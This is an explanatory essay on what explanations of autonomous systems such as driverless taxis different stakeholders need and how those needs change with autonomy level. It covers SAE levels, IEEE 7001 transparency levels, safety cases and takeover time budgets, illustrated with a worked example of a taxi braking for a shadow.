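# Explanations for the safety of autonomous systems: what different people need to know, and how this changes with the level of autonomy

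## Autonomy, explanations and safety cases: the basic ideas

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that make decisions and carry them out with limited or no human control at the time. Examples include driverless cars, drones, some inspection robots and some medical software. We can ask a human driver why they braked, but when a driverless car brakes, the answer has to come from the car itself, its records or the people who built it. Engineers call such an answer an explanation, and researchers are increasingly studying what it should contain, whom it helps and whether it makes anyone safer.

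Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger at 50 kilometres an hour along a straight, dry road that looks empty. It brakes hard and stops in its lane, and a van behind runs into its bumper at walking pace. Five people want to know why the taxi stopped. The passenger is wondering whether to stay in the car. A remote operator, who monitors several taxis from a control room and can advise them, has to decide whether this one should drive on. An engineer at the company is looking for a fault. A certifier must decide whether taxis of this type may keep carrying people, and an accident investigator must establish what happened. All five are stakeholders, a term for anyone who uses, supervises, builds, approves or investigates a system, or is affected by its behaviour. The explanation "the car detected something in the road" might satisfy the passenger but would be almost useless to the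 engineer.

### Grades of autonomy

The definition of "autonomous" is disputed. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposed transparency standard that defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to input, with more or less human intervention depending on its level of autonomy. Both the taxi and a program that recommends loans meet this definition. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) gives a much narrower definition, under which an autonomous system can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside control. A taxi that cannot decide to move to another city, or to carry parcels instead of passengers, would then be only automated. The broader definition suits the study of explanations better, because the question "why did it do that?" arises as soon as a machine acts without a person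 choosing the action.

The usual scale for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades driving automation from 0 to 5 by the roles of the human and the system. Two duties matter most. The first is watching the road and responding to what is there. The second is the fallback, which means acting when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) it was designed for.

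| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who handles a failure | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1 | Driver Assistance (steering or speed) | Driver | Driver | Supervised autonomy |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation (steering and speed) | Driver | Driver | Supervised autonomy |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | Human, on request | Autonomy with handover |
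| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | Full autonomy, within limits |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | Full autonomy |

The last column groups the levels into three regimes that also apply outside driving. They follow a division in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers the approval of machine learning in safety-critical equipment. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts while a human watches and can overrule it at any moment. Under autonomy with handover, the system acts alone but may issue a takeover request, a signal asking a human to resume control within a limited time. Under full autonomy, the system completes its function without human intervention, including reaching a safe state after a failure. The regimes fit SAE's lowest levels only loosely, since a Level 1 feature that only holds a set speed is hardly autonomous.

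A Level 4 car may ask someone to drive, as a Level 3 car does. According to the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, the person must respond at Level 3 to maintain safety, while at Level 4 the person needs to respond only to reach the destination. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the edition of SAE's document published jointly with ISO, gives examples of both. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature encounters a crash scene and asks the human to take over. It can keep driving for at least several seconds, and the human then steers around the wreck. A Level 4 vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. The standard calls such a stable stop a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 features can reach one without human help when there is a clear shoulder, but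 they are still Level 3 because they cannot guarantee it.

By this test the taxi is a Level 4 vehicle and works under full autonomy. A remote operator watches over it, but the taxi must still stop safely if the operator is away. If a company's vehicles needed a prompt reply from the operator to avoid a crash, they would be working under a different regime, however the company advertised them.

SAE's levels also describe the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. They describe expected roles, so a driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 or 2 feature is on still has the role of driver. Much of the difficulty with explanations in cars comes from the difference between that role and what the person is actually doing.

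Other fields use a scale of "loops". The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a scale from human control to human-out-of-the-loop. Between these are human-in-the-loop, where the application cannot finish any task without a person's confirmation, and human-on-the-loop, where people can override its decisions. This scale also matches the three regimes imperfectly. The White Paper treats a diagnosis that a doctor reviews before the final decision as supervised autonomy, but on the catalogue's scale a mandatory review puts the human in the loop. A Level 2 car, by contrast, acts without waiting for confirmation, and the driver can override it afterwards if there is time.

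### What an explanation is

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare several published definitions of an explanation and build a common one. They define an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. That person represents a target group and has the group's background knowledge. They deliberately use the weaker phrase "contributes to" because two of the older definitions require an explanation to *make* its recipients understand, which a single message seldom does. Their definition also allows one system to explain another. For example, a phone app might explain the taxi's braking to the passenger, and a console might explain it to the operator.

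*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* defines understanding a system as being able to draw inferences about its behaviour without having to try it out. Explanations help by filling in a person's mental model, which is their idea of how the system behaves and why. A passenger who understands why an autonomous taxi braked can make a reasonable guess at whether it will brake again at the next corner. How much detail a person needs depends on the purpose. Predicting where a ball will land, for example, does not require general relativity.

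Around the word "explanation" stand three others that writers use in conflicting ways. ISO/IEC (2025), in a technical specification on the subject, concedes that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". The conflicts are more than a matter of taste:

- **Transparency.** For Winfield and colleagues it is a transfer of information that must be honest, relevant to the causes of some behaviour, and meaningful to the person receiving it. For ISO/IEC it is the communication of appropriate information about a system, which may concern its performance, its limitations or its data sources and need not explain any particular act.
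- **Explainability.** Winfield and colleagues reserve the word for what non-experts can access, so a log that only an engineer can read adds transparency but no explainability. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, repeats an earlier ISO definition: the ability of a system to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. The 2025 specification moves the emphasis to the audience, who must be able to comprehend the reasons for the behaviour.
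- **Interpretability.** The White Paper uses it for how readily a person can connect some representation with their own mental model. Proposed definitions published by the AI Standards Hub make it the broader goal and list explainability methods as one way of getting there. The 2025 specification does roughly the reverse and takes explainability as the umbrella term.

A reader comparing two studies should therefore check what each measured before deciding that the studies disagree. The least confusing definitions treat an explanation as information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form its recipient can use. They treat explainability as the capacity to supply explanations, transparency as openness about the system more generally, and interpretability as how easily a person can follow a model's workings directly.

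### Scope, timing and truth

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reason for one decision, such as that the taxi braked at 14:07 because its software classified a shadow as a pedestrian. A global explanation describes how the system generally makes decisions, such as that it brakes for any object it rates as probably human, even at low confidence. An investigator can start with the local explanation to understand this collision, then use the global one to consider how every other taxi in the fleet might behave.

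Explanations also differ in timing. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort them by whether they come before a decision, at the same time, or afterwards. For the taxi, these might be a leaflet on how it reacts to unclear objects, a message on the screen as it brakes, and a written report the next week. "Before" can mean before the decision or before the manoeuvre. A car's announcement of a lane change two seconds ahead comes after the decision but before the manoeuvre. "Post hoc" is also ambiguous, because ISO/IEC uses it for analysis of a model after its *training*. A post hoc explanation in that sense could appear on the screen while the taxi is still slowing down.

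The most important distinction for safety is between faithful explanations, which give the actual cause of a decision, and merely plausible ones, which give a reason that sounds right. Suppose the shadow caused the stop, but the passenger's screen reads "Slowing for traffic ahead". This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the program that composes messages may be separate from the one that controls the brakes, and may select the most likely reason for a car to slow down on such a road. The passenger is content, the operator clears the taxi to continue, and the engineer never hears about the shadow. A faithful message, such as "Pedestrian detected" with no pedestrian in sight, might have sounded worse but been far more useful.

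Definitions of explanation differ in how they treat this danger. Winfield and colleagues exclude false and deceptive information from their definition. Leue and colleagues first define explanation by its contribution to understanding, then propose adding correctness to the definition. McDermid and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which providers present an explanation as more exact than it is, and this creates unjustified trust. Many technical methods only approximate the model they describe, so their explanations can be more or less faithful to it.

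Even a perfectly faithful account only describes how the decision came about; it does not justify it. Developers of a pedestrian detector have to trade false alarms against missed pedestrians, and they may accept many false alarms for the sake of safety. If that is why the taxi stops for shadows, the justification lies in a choice that people made during development. McDermid and colleagues argue that those people have to answer for that choice.

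### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

The certifier's question is about the whole service, and the usual way to answer it is with a safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The British defence standard quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) has a similar definition, but omits "acceptably" and requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Both definitions cover safety for a particular use and environment, not safety in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform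 in 1988.

A very small safety case for the taxi could run to three lines:

- *Claim:* In its approved district, the taxi's needless hard braking poses an acceptably low risk to people behind it.
- *Argument:* The risk is acceptably low because such braking is rare and because following drivers normally have time to stop.
- *Evidence:* Test logs counting needless hard stops per million kilometres, and measurements of the gap to the following vehicle at each stop.

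Much of the value of writing the case out like this is that it becomes easy to challenge. A reviewer can ask whether the tests included winter, when shadows are long. They can also ask who decided that a given stop was needless, and how that person knew what the taxi had reacted to. The last question is one place where a safety case uses explanations.

Real cases have far more than three lines, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, sets out an argument as a tree. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols. The taxi's claim goes in a rectangle at the top, called a "goal". Below it, a parallelogram called a "strategy" gives the line of reasoning, which is to argue over how often the taxi brakes needlessly and what happens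 behind it when it does. Two smaller goals sit below the strategy, one about rarity and one about stopping time, and each leads to a circle, called a "solution", that refers to the evidence. The approved district appears at the side as context. An oval marked "A" records an assumption, perhaps that traffic will follow the taxi no more closely in service than it did in the tests. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that the engineers have not yet supported.

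One item may support several claims, so the drawing is not strictly a tree, but no claim may end up supporting itself through a loop. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses another notation, called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. SCSC says plainly that its own notation documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true.

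### Kinds of evidence

Asking whether explanations make autonomous systems safer raises several questions, and different research methods address different ones. Conceptual frameworks, based on reasoning and professional experience, set out which explanations different people should need and how these should change as humans hand over control. Interviews and surveys show what passengers, operators and engineers ask for, though a passenger may ask for a message that doesn't make them safer.

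Researchers run controlled experiments to learn whether an explanation changes what people do. They might give one group of drivers a reason with the takeover request and another group the request alone, then compare how well each group takes over. Most of these experiments use simulators or screens, where nobody can get hurt, and trials on real vehicles test whether the effects persist despite motion, traffic and boredom. Researchers have to check separately whether the explanation is faithful by testing it against the system, for instance by removing the shadow from the camera image and seeing whether the taxi still brakes.

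Accident investigations and companies' disclosures to regulators record what people needed to know after something went wrong, and what they could not find out. But they cover only a few, highly unusual events. Published safety cases show how engineers use explanations to argue for approval, and how much of the argument would still hold without them.

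## Frameworks that match explanations to stakeholders

Researchers and standards writers have tried to work out, before any experiment, who needs an explanation of an autonomous system and what the explanation should contain. Most of their frameworks begin with a list of people. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York also ask what each person wants the explanation for, which makes their framework more useful than a list of roles.

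### Stakeholders and their purposes

The York framework has eight classes of stakeholder. End users, such as car drivers and the taxi's passenger, use the system and are directly affected by it. Expert users, such as doctors, remote pilots and the taxi's remote operator, also use the system but are mainly accountable for its effects on others. Prediction-recipients, such as patients and mortgage applicants, are affected by the system without using it. "Prediction" here covers any output, including a car's decision to stop. The other classes are regulators, service providers, accident investigators, insurers, and lawyers and the courts, who form a single class.

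People in these classes may want an explanation for any of six purposes:

- **Clarity:** understanding the model or its output at all, which every other purpose requires.
- **Compliance:** checking the system against law, regulation or best practice.
- **Confidence:** judging how far to rely on an output before acting on it.
- **Consent and control:** agreeing to what the system proposes, or taking over from it properly. A driver who receives a takeover request has to understand it well enough to drive.
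- **Challenge:** contesting a decision, as someone refused a loan might.
- **Continual improvement:** finding faults and correcting them.

The purpose largely determines when the explanation should come and how much it should cover. A regulator who wants confidence in a system needs a global explanation before anyone deploys it, because approval covers everything the system might do. A doctor who wants confidence in one diagnosis needs a local explanation immediately. McDermid and colleagues set out such combinations in a table, which they offer as illustrative:

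| Stakeholder and scenario | Purposes | Timing | Scope | Techniques named in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances |
| Service provider deploying it | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Before deployment | Global | The same |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the incident | Global and local | Permutation feature importance, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, counterfactuals |
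| End user of a service | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | Local | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |
| Expert user taking advice from a system | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Global and local | Permutation feature importance, interpretable models, counterfactuals |
| Prediction-recipient | Challenge | With the decision | Local | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |

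The last column dates from 2021, and McDermid and colleagues expected the choice of methods to keep changing. Several of the techniques measure how much each input contributed to an output. Permutation feature importance shuffles one input's values across a dataset and measures how much worse the model performs. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP use a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players, with the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Calculating the shares exactly would require trying every combination of inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, so in practice KernelSHAP approximates them. TreeSHAP is efficient but works only on models built from decision trees. DeepLIFT, made for neural networks, compares each artificial neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral input, such as a black image.

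The remaining techniques use examples. A counterfactual is a similar input that would have produced a different output. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model go wrong. Influential instances are the training examples that shaped the model most. McDermid and colleagues concede that adversarial examples and influential instances are more useful for making a model robust than for explaining it.

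The table gives end users a local explanation at the moment of decision, but according to the surrounding text, such explanations may not be useful to drivers in practice. One difficulty is speed. The DeepLIFT charts for a hospital model took one to two minutes to produce on a modest computer, and a taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in one minute. Another difficulty, which Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, is that most research on explainable AI deals with a single neural network, while a car combines several interacting systems. For example, a picture of the pixels that led to the label "pedestrian" does not show why the planning software triggered an emergency stop instead of slowing the car down.

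### Describing a model and justifying it

The output of these techniques, like any faithful explanation, describes a decision but does not justify it. For example, a technique might show that a dark patch on the road triggered the taxi's pedestrian alarm. The model gave weight to such patches because doing so helped it get correct answers in training, on images that people had selected. Only those people can tell a certifier whether the images covered every type of junction in the country.

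ISO/IEC's specification uses "justification" in another sense. It defines a rationale as the information on which a system based its decision, and a justification as information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. If a cat was sitting beyond the shadow and the taxi's software missed it, "There was a cat in the road" would justify the stop in this sense, but it would not be the reason the taxi stopped. The specification accepts both as explanations, so anyone who receives one should ask which kind it is.

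Some researchers argue that critical decisions should rest only on models simple enough for people to inspect directly. McDermid and colleagues see a trade-off, because simple models are often less capable. DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments described in the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), takes the simple approach. It suggests diagnoses by applying rules that clinicians specified, so staff can examine how it reached them. Such rules are much harder to write for tasks like recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

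### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described became IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), and it is still active. As in the draft, its definition of transparency covers information "from an autonomous system or its designers" (quoted in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). A manual or a record of a design decision can therefore count, as can a message from the machine.

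The standard has five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group it sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system offered at the time of drafting, and some higher levels called for techniques that were still in research. Winfield and colleagues give shortened definitions from the draft for two of the groups, worded for robots:

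| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual setting out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, stamped with date and time, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
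| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the last action in text or speech | As level 2, in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, with tools for visualising the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels do not build on one another, so a company could supply the simulation without the manual. The assessor only checks whether each feature is present. This makes the standard easy to apply, but a taxi could earn level 3 for users by having a "why" button even if its answers never help passengers make decisions. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that, when drafting the standard, the working group sometimes could not foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it hard to know what to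 require.

The worked assessment is of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet, recognises faces, holds conversations and crawls. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual that covers risks such as a child's addiction to the toy, and families get an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces, when it wakes, that it is a robot. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, because it has passed a European toy-safety standard and they can read how its makers validated it, and for lawyers, because they can see an ethical risk assessment. It reaches level 2 for investigators only because that risk assessment recommended adding a data log. If the bear crawled into someone's path and tripped them, the log would record which motors moved, but not what the bear's software had decided or why.

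A second fictional example, a cleaning robot for hospitals, needs level 3 for investigators. Its makers may leave out the reasons for its decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. This reasoning does not apply to a driverless taxi, so level 4 looks like a sensible minimum. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, driverless cars carried simple event recorders that showed what went wrong but not why.

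A log of reasons also needs an agreed format. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts one, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. One field holds a code for each decision and the reason for it. That field is optional, so investigators could have a recorder that conforms to the format but no record of why the robot acted as it did.

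### Where the frameworks disagree

Omeiza and colleagues divide the stakeholders in autonomous driving into just three classes. Class A covers passengers, pedestrians, other road users and "auxiliary drivers", who may take part in the driving. Class B covers developers and repair technicians, and Class C covers regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. The people involved in the taxi's stop fit the three schemes as follows:

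| Person | McDermid and colleagues | IEEE 7001 | Omeiza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | End user | User | Class A |
| Remote operator | Expert user | User, loosely | Not listed |
| Engineer | Service provider | Applies the standard | Class B |
| Certifier | Regulator | Certifier | Class C |
| Investigator | Investigator | Investigator | Class C |
| Van driver | Prediction-recipient, loosely | Public and bystanders | Class A |

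The broad classes hide differences that matter for safety. Class A groups a passenger who can only wait with an auxiliary driver who may have seconds to take the wheel. Class C groups a certifier deciding about a fleet's future operation with an investigator reconstructing a single past incident. Omeiza and colleagues also distinguish between the questions people ask. The answer to "Why did you stop?" gives a cause, while the answer to "Why did you not slow down gently?" compares what happened with something that did not. "What would you do if a child ran out?" is about a hypothetical case, and "What are you doing?" can be answered without giving a cause.

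In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger consider what lawyers need to know in civil claims for compensation. To win against a manufacturer, an injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This could mean showing that a sensor failed, or that the developers had not trained the system for the place where it was operating. A court may also want failure rates for the whole fleet. To win against a user, the injured person generally has to prove that the user was at fault, so the court needs to know when the user could rely on the system, whether they could override it and what information they had.

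Courts may therefore want what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, accounts of the explanations that other people received. If the operator let the taxi drive on, a judge may want to see exactly what the console showed, so companies have reason to store every message their vehicles send. A court may sometimes need only to establish whether the company tested the system adequately for its environment and marketed it responsibly, rather than precisely what happened inside the software. Buiten and colleagues also warn against letting companies plead that nobody can know why an AI system acted as it did.

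Most of these explanations come after the event, or go to people who already have some connection with the vehicle. Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues propose in *Explain It for Safety* that a vehicle should also explain itself to other road users, early enough to prevent a crash. In their main example, an automated car meets a sudden obstacle. It could hit the obstacle, hit the roadside posts or swerve into the oncoming lane, where another vehicle is approaching. They model this as a game between two parties in which each could achieve its goals if it controlled the other, but no joint plan satisfies both.

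Engineers would then work through four steps at the design stage. First, they list the outcomes an explanation might bring about, such as the oncoming vehicle moving over. Second, they describe the kinds of road user who might be coming the other way. Third, they work out which kinds leave the risk too high. Finally, they add an ideal explanation to the game and see whether the risk becomes tolerable. An oncoming vehicle certified to help others would make room once alerted to the obstacle, but an uncertified one might not.

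In the ideal case that Schwammberger and colleagues describe, the explanation is instantaneous, the first car knows its own beliefs and goals, and the other party takes in the message without any conflict with what it already believes. They accept that engineers must replace these assumptions with realistic requirements or give up on explaining as a safety measure. Their proposal is an argument about design, and they report no trial of it. One of their examples suggests a limit. They consider "Don't merge!" easier for a cyclist about to merge in front of a car that cannot stop to take in than a sentence giving the reason. That message is a command, so the most useful message may not be an explanation when time is very short. A message to the van behind the taxi would have come no earlier than the brake lights.

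### A test of relevance

These frameworks sort people in different ways, but they draw on similar considerations, and four questions cover most of them:

1. Which decision does the recipient face?
2. How long do they have?
3. What do they already know?
4. What can they change?

The first comes from McDermid and colleagues' purposes, and the second from their timings and from the traffic conflicts. The third reflects IEEE 7001's requirement that information be meaningful to its recipient. The fourth follows ISO/IEC's reasoning that a developer, who can modify a system, benefits from learning about its inner workings, whereas a loan applicant benefits more from learning about factors within their own control.

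An explanation should include a fact if it could affect the recipient's decision, they don't already know it, and they can absorb it in time. Some people will need no explanation, and Leue and colleagues note that not every stakeholder wants one.

An explanation has to be true before it is judged against the four questions. ISO/IEC allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may do little harm to a loan applicant, but the taxi's false message, "Slowing for traffic ahead", could satisfy all four questions and still be dangerous.

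| Recipient | Decision | Time | Already knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Stay in the car or get out | Seconds | Almost nothing about the system | Their own actions |
| Remote operator | Hold the taxi, move it or send help | Under a minute | How the taxis usually behave | What this taxi does next |
| Engineer | What to repair | Days | The software | The software and its training |
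| Certifier | Whether the service may continue | Days or weeks | The safety case | The conditions of approval |
| Investigator | What caused the collision | Months | Crash investigation, but not this software | Recommendations to prevent another |

### Five explanations of one stop

Suppose low sunlight threw the shadow of a tree across the road and the taxi's camera software took it for a pedestrian. The figures in these explanations are invented. The passenger's message should appear on the screen, and through the speaker, as soon as the taxi has stopped:

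> The car braked because its camera detected a possible pedestrian. A van then bumped into the car from behind. Please stay seated with your belt on while an operator checks the road. If you are hurt, press the red button.

Confidence scores would not help the passenger choose between staying and getting out. The operator does need to know that the sensors disagree:

> Taxi 31 has stopped in its lane after braking hard. The camera detects a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, with low confidence. The laser scanner and radar detect nothing there. A van has hit the rear bumper at about 5 km/h. Live video and the passenger's microphone are on. You can hold the taxi in place and send help, or move it to the lay-by 60 metres ahead. If you do nothing, it will stay in its lane with its hazard lights on.

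This message cannot mention a shadow, because the taxi's software still classifies the shape as a person, but the operator can see the mistake in the video. The message's last sentence follows an example in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, where a robo-taxi in worsening weather alerts its operator that it will make an emergency stop unless a human takes control. The operator may also have questions. Leue and colleagues treat explaining as a two-way exchange that continues until the recipient understands enough, and the console should allow for that.

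The engineer can wait for a fuller analysis:

> The taxi was running software version 8.2. The detector scored the object 0.43 for "pedestrian" in six consecutive frames. The threshold for emergency braking is 0.40, and the planner does not require confirmation from a second sensor. When we masked the shadow in the recorded frames and replayed them, the score fell to 0.05 and the taxi did not brake. The training set has few images of long shadows on dry roads. The frames and logs are attached.

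The certifier needs to know about the fleet, and about the choice that people made:

> Our taxis brake hard when the camera's pedestrian score for an object is 0.40 or higher, even if the other sensors find nothing. We set the threshold low to avoid missing real pedestrians, and accepted more false alarms. Over the last 2 million kilometres the fleet made 9 needless hard stops, or 4.5 per million, while our safety case assumed no more than 2. Seven of the 9 occurred in low winter sun, and one led to a collision. We propose to keep the taxis off the road in those conditions until we have retrained the detector.

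This is the only one of the five explanations that defends a decision as well as describing one. The certifier may reject the defence, but can at least see what the company traded away. The investigator should receive a timeline, with the evidence behind it:

> 14:07:10.2: camera software reports a pedestrian 25 metres ahead.
> 14:07:10.3: planner selects an emergency stop. Recorded reason: "pedestrian in path".
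> 14:07:10.4: brakes begin to slow the taxi from 50 km/h.
> 14:07:12.1: taxi is stationary.
> 14:07:13.0: van, previously 14 metres behind, hits the taxi at 5 km/h.
> 14:07:13.5: first message appears on the passenger's screen.
> 14:07:15.0: operator's console shows the alert.
> We attach the raw sensor data, the full text of both messages and the software needed to replay the event. The taxi has no rear camera, so we have no video of the van.

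The log records the reason the software acted on, but that reason was mistaken about the road. The raw data has to come with the log so that an investigator can compare what the software concluded with what the road was actually like. The texts of the messages would also let a court see what the passenger and operator knew.

### What the frameworks cannot establish

This reasoning doesn't show that the passenger would stay seated, or that the operator would decide better with the longer message. McDermid and colleagues call the link between purposes and types of explanation a hypothesis, drawn from their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and ask for empirical studies to confirm it. The wider field has a similar weakness. Omeiza and colleagues classify 12 of 20 earlier works on explanations for driving and robot planning as choosing the form of explanation entirely from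 "unvalidated guidelines", meaning the researchers' own experience without user studies to support it.

General frameworks may also fit particular machines poorly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends working out the requirements for each system carefully, because engineers have no detailed definition of explainability to reuse. For example, people often prefer explanations that refer to a goal, but for some behaviours, naming the condition that allowed the action helps more.

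People can also have more than one role. McDermid and colleagues note that an expert user may want both to check that a model complies with regulations and to decide whether to trust its latest output. The taxi's passenger might need a two-sentence explanation on the day, then the investigator's full timeline a month later when claiming compensation for a sore neck. By then the operator could be a witness, trying to show that the console gave too little information for a safe decision.

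## Analyses of how explanation needs change as autonomy rises

A person who can still overrule a machine needs a different explanation from someone who can only find out later what it did. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) work out what explanations people need under supervised autonomy, autonomy with handover and full autonomy. Most contributors to this white paper came from transport and defence organisations, among them Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF. They considered only models that finish learning before entering service. Their conclusions about explanations come from reasoning about certification, so these conclusions still need testing with drivers and pilots.

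### Interpretability against completeness

Delseny and colleagues start from a trade-off between interpretability and completeness. An explanation should fit the recipient's mental model (interpretability) and describe the system well enough for the recipient to reach a goal (completeness). Completeness consists of precision, which is the amount of detail, and scope, which is the conditions under which the explanation holds.

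Delseny and colleagues expect ordinary users to need highly interpretable information with little detail, and developers to need precision. The explanation "The taxi brakes for shadows" is easy to interpret, but an engineer would find it incomplete because it gives no scores or thresholds and doesn't say whether the taxi brakes for every shadow or only for long ones on dry roads. A printout of every number in the detector's neural network would let the engineer reproduce the decision exactly, but reading it would teach them almost nothing.

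In expert systems, a kind of AI program popular in the 1990s, specialists wrote their knowledge as if-then rules and could inspect and correct each one. But a decision could draw on a great many rules, and being able to read each rule did not let users follow how the program had selected them. Restating the rules did not solve this problem, so developers built a second generation of systems that answered "what?", "why?" and "how?" in a dialogue. Machine learning makes explanation harder, because a trained model may rely on features that match no concept a person already has.

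In 2021 Delseny and colleagues judged that methods for explaining a model's actual decisions were not fully reliable and were sometimes not feasible. They also pointed out that a sufficiently complete causal model of a neural network could replace the network.

### What people need in each regime

Under supervised autonomy, the human has to decide whether to overrule the system. A doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis usually has time to think, and needs to know why the model chose that diagnosis over the alternatives. A driver supervising a Level 2 car has to see immediately what the car has decided and which object caused the decision. Delseny and colleagues suggest augmented-reality displays that mark threats and the car's planned path. If the displayed path avoids a parked lorry but runs through a cyclist, the driver can see the mistake without knowing anything about the software.

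They consider a causal account of the model's processing less important in this situation. But the display still has to identify the object that actually caused the decision. A screen that outlines everything the cameras detect leaves the driver to guess which object made the car brake.

Under autonomy with handover, the system must first detect that it needs help. A monitoring program can check whether the current input is unlike the training data, and whether the model can distinguish between the possible answers. If there is a problem, the system can pass control to a fail-safe program or to a human. The human then has very little time to learn four things:

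- what is happening around the vehicle
- why they have to take over
- what problem the system could not solve
- what they can do now.

None of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. Delseny and colleagues warn that explaining it could be counterproductive when a person has to react fast. An understanding of the system's purpose, limits and fail-safe strategy is more useful. For example, a driver who knows that the car will stop in its lane if nobody responds can judge whether stopping there would be dangerous.

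Under full autonomy, explanations matter most before and after operation. The authority needs strong guarantees about the system's behaviour in a very wide range of circumstances before approving it. Explanations could help the authority's staff understand the design, but Delseny and colleagues caution that developers may not be able to produce precise and correct ones.

After a catastrophic failure, investigators look for the root cause. Engineers also need to know the failure's scope, meaning the other circumstances in which it could happen. The scope is hard to establish because the model formed its own internal categories during training. The taxi that stopped for the shadow of a tree might also stop for a patch of oil, a wet manhole cover or the shadow of a lamp post. An engineer who retrained the model only on tree shadows could leave those faults in place.

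### A time budget for a takeover

A driver has time to read only a short explanation during a handover. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) gives its driver 10 seconds to take over, and the driver reads 4 words a second. Reading a 20-word message would take 5 of those 10 seconds, during which the car would travel 150 metres.

| Message | Reading time | Distance covered while reading | Time left to look, decide and act |
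|---|---|---|---|
| "The system cannot identify the road layout because temporary markings conflict with the map. Please take control and move left." (20 words) | 5 s | 150 m | 5 s |
| "Roadworks ahead. Take the wheel and move left." (8 words) | 2 s | 60 m | 8 s |
| A warning tone the driver already knows | Almost none | Almost none | Nearly 10 s |

If the driver has *T* seconds in total, needs *s* of them to look and act, and reads *r* words a second, the message can have at most *r* × (*T* − *s*) words. Here, a driver who needs 8 seconds to look and act can read 8 words, and a driver who needs all 10 can read none. The limit is lower if the driver doesn't start reading immediately. A spoken message would let the driver keep watching the road, but at 2.5 words a second the longer message would last 8 seconds. Only experiments can establish how long drivers need.

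The shorter message leaves out the conflict between the markings and the map. This is the problem the system could not solve, one of the four things Delseny and colleagues want the driver to know. A manufacturer could teach drivers before their first trip that the car may struggle with temporary markings, and put the details of each handover in an app for them to read later.

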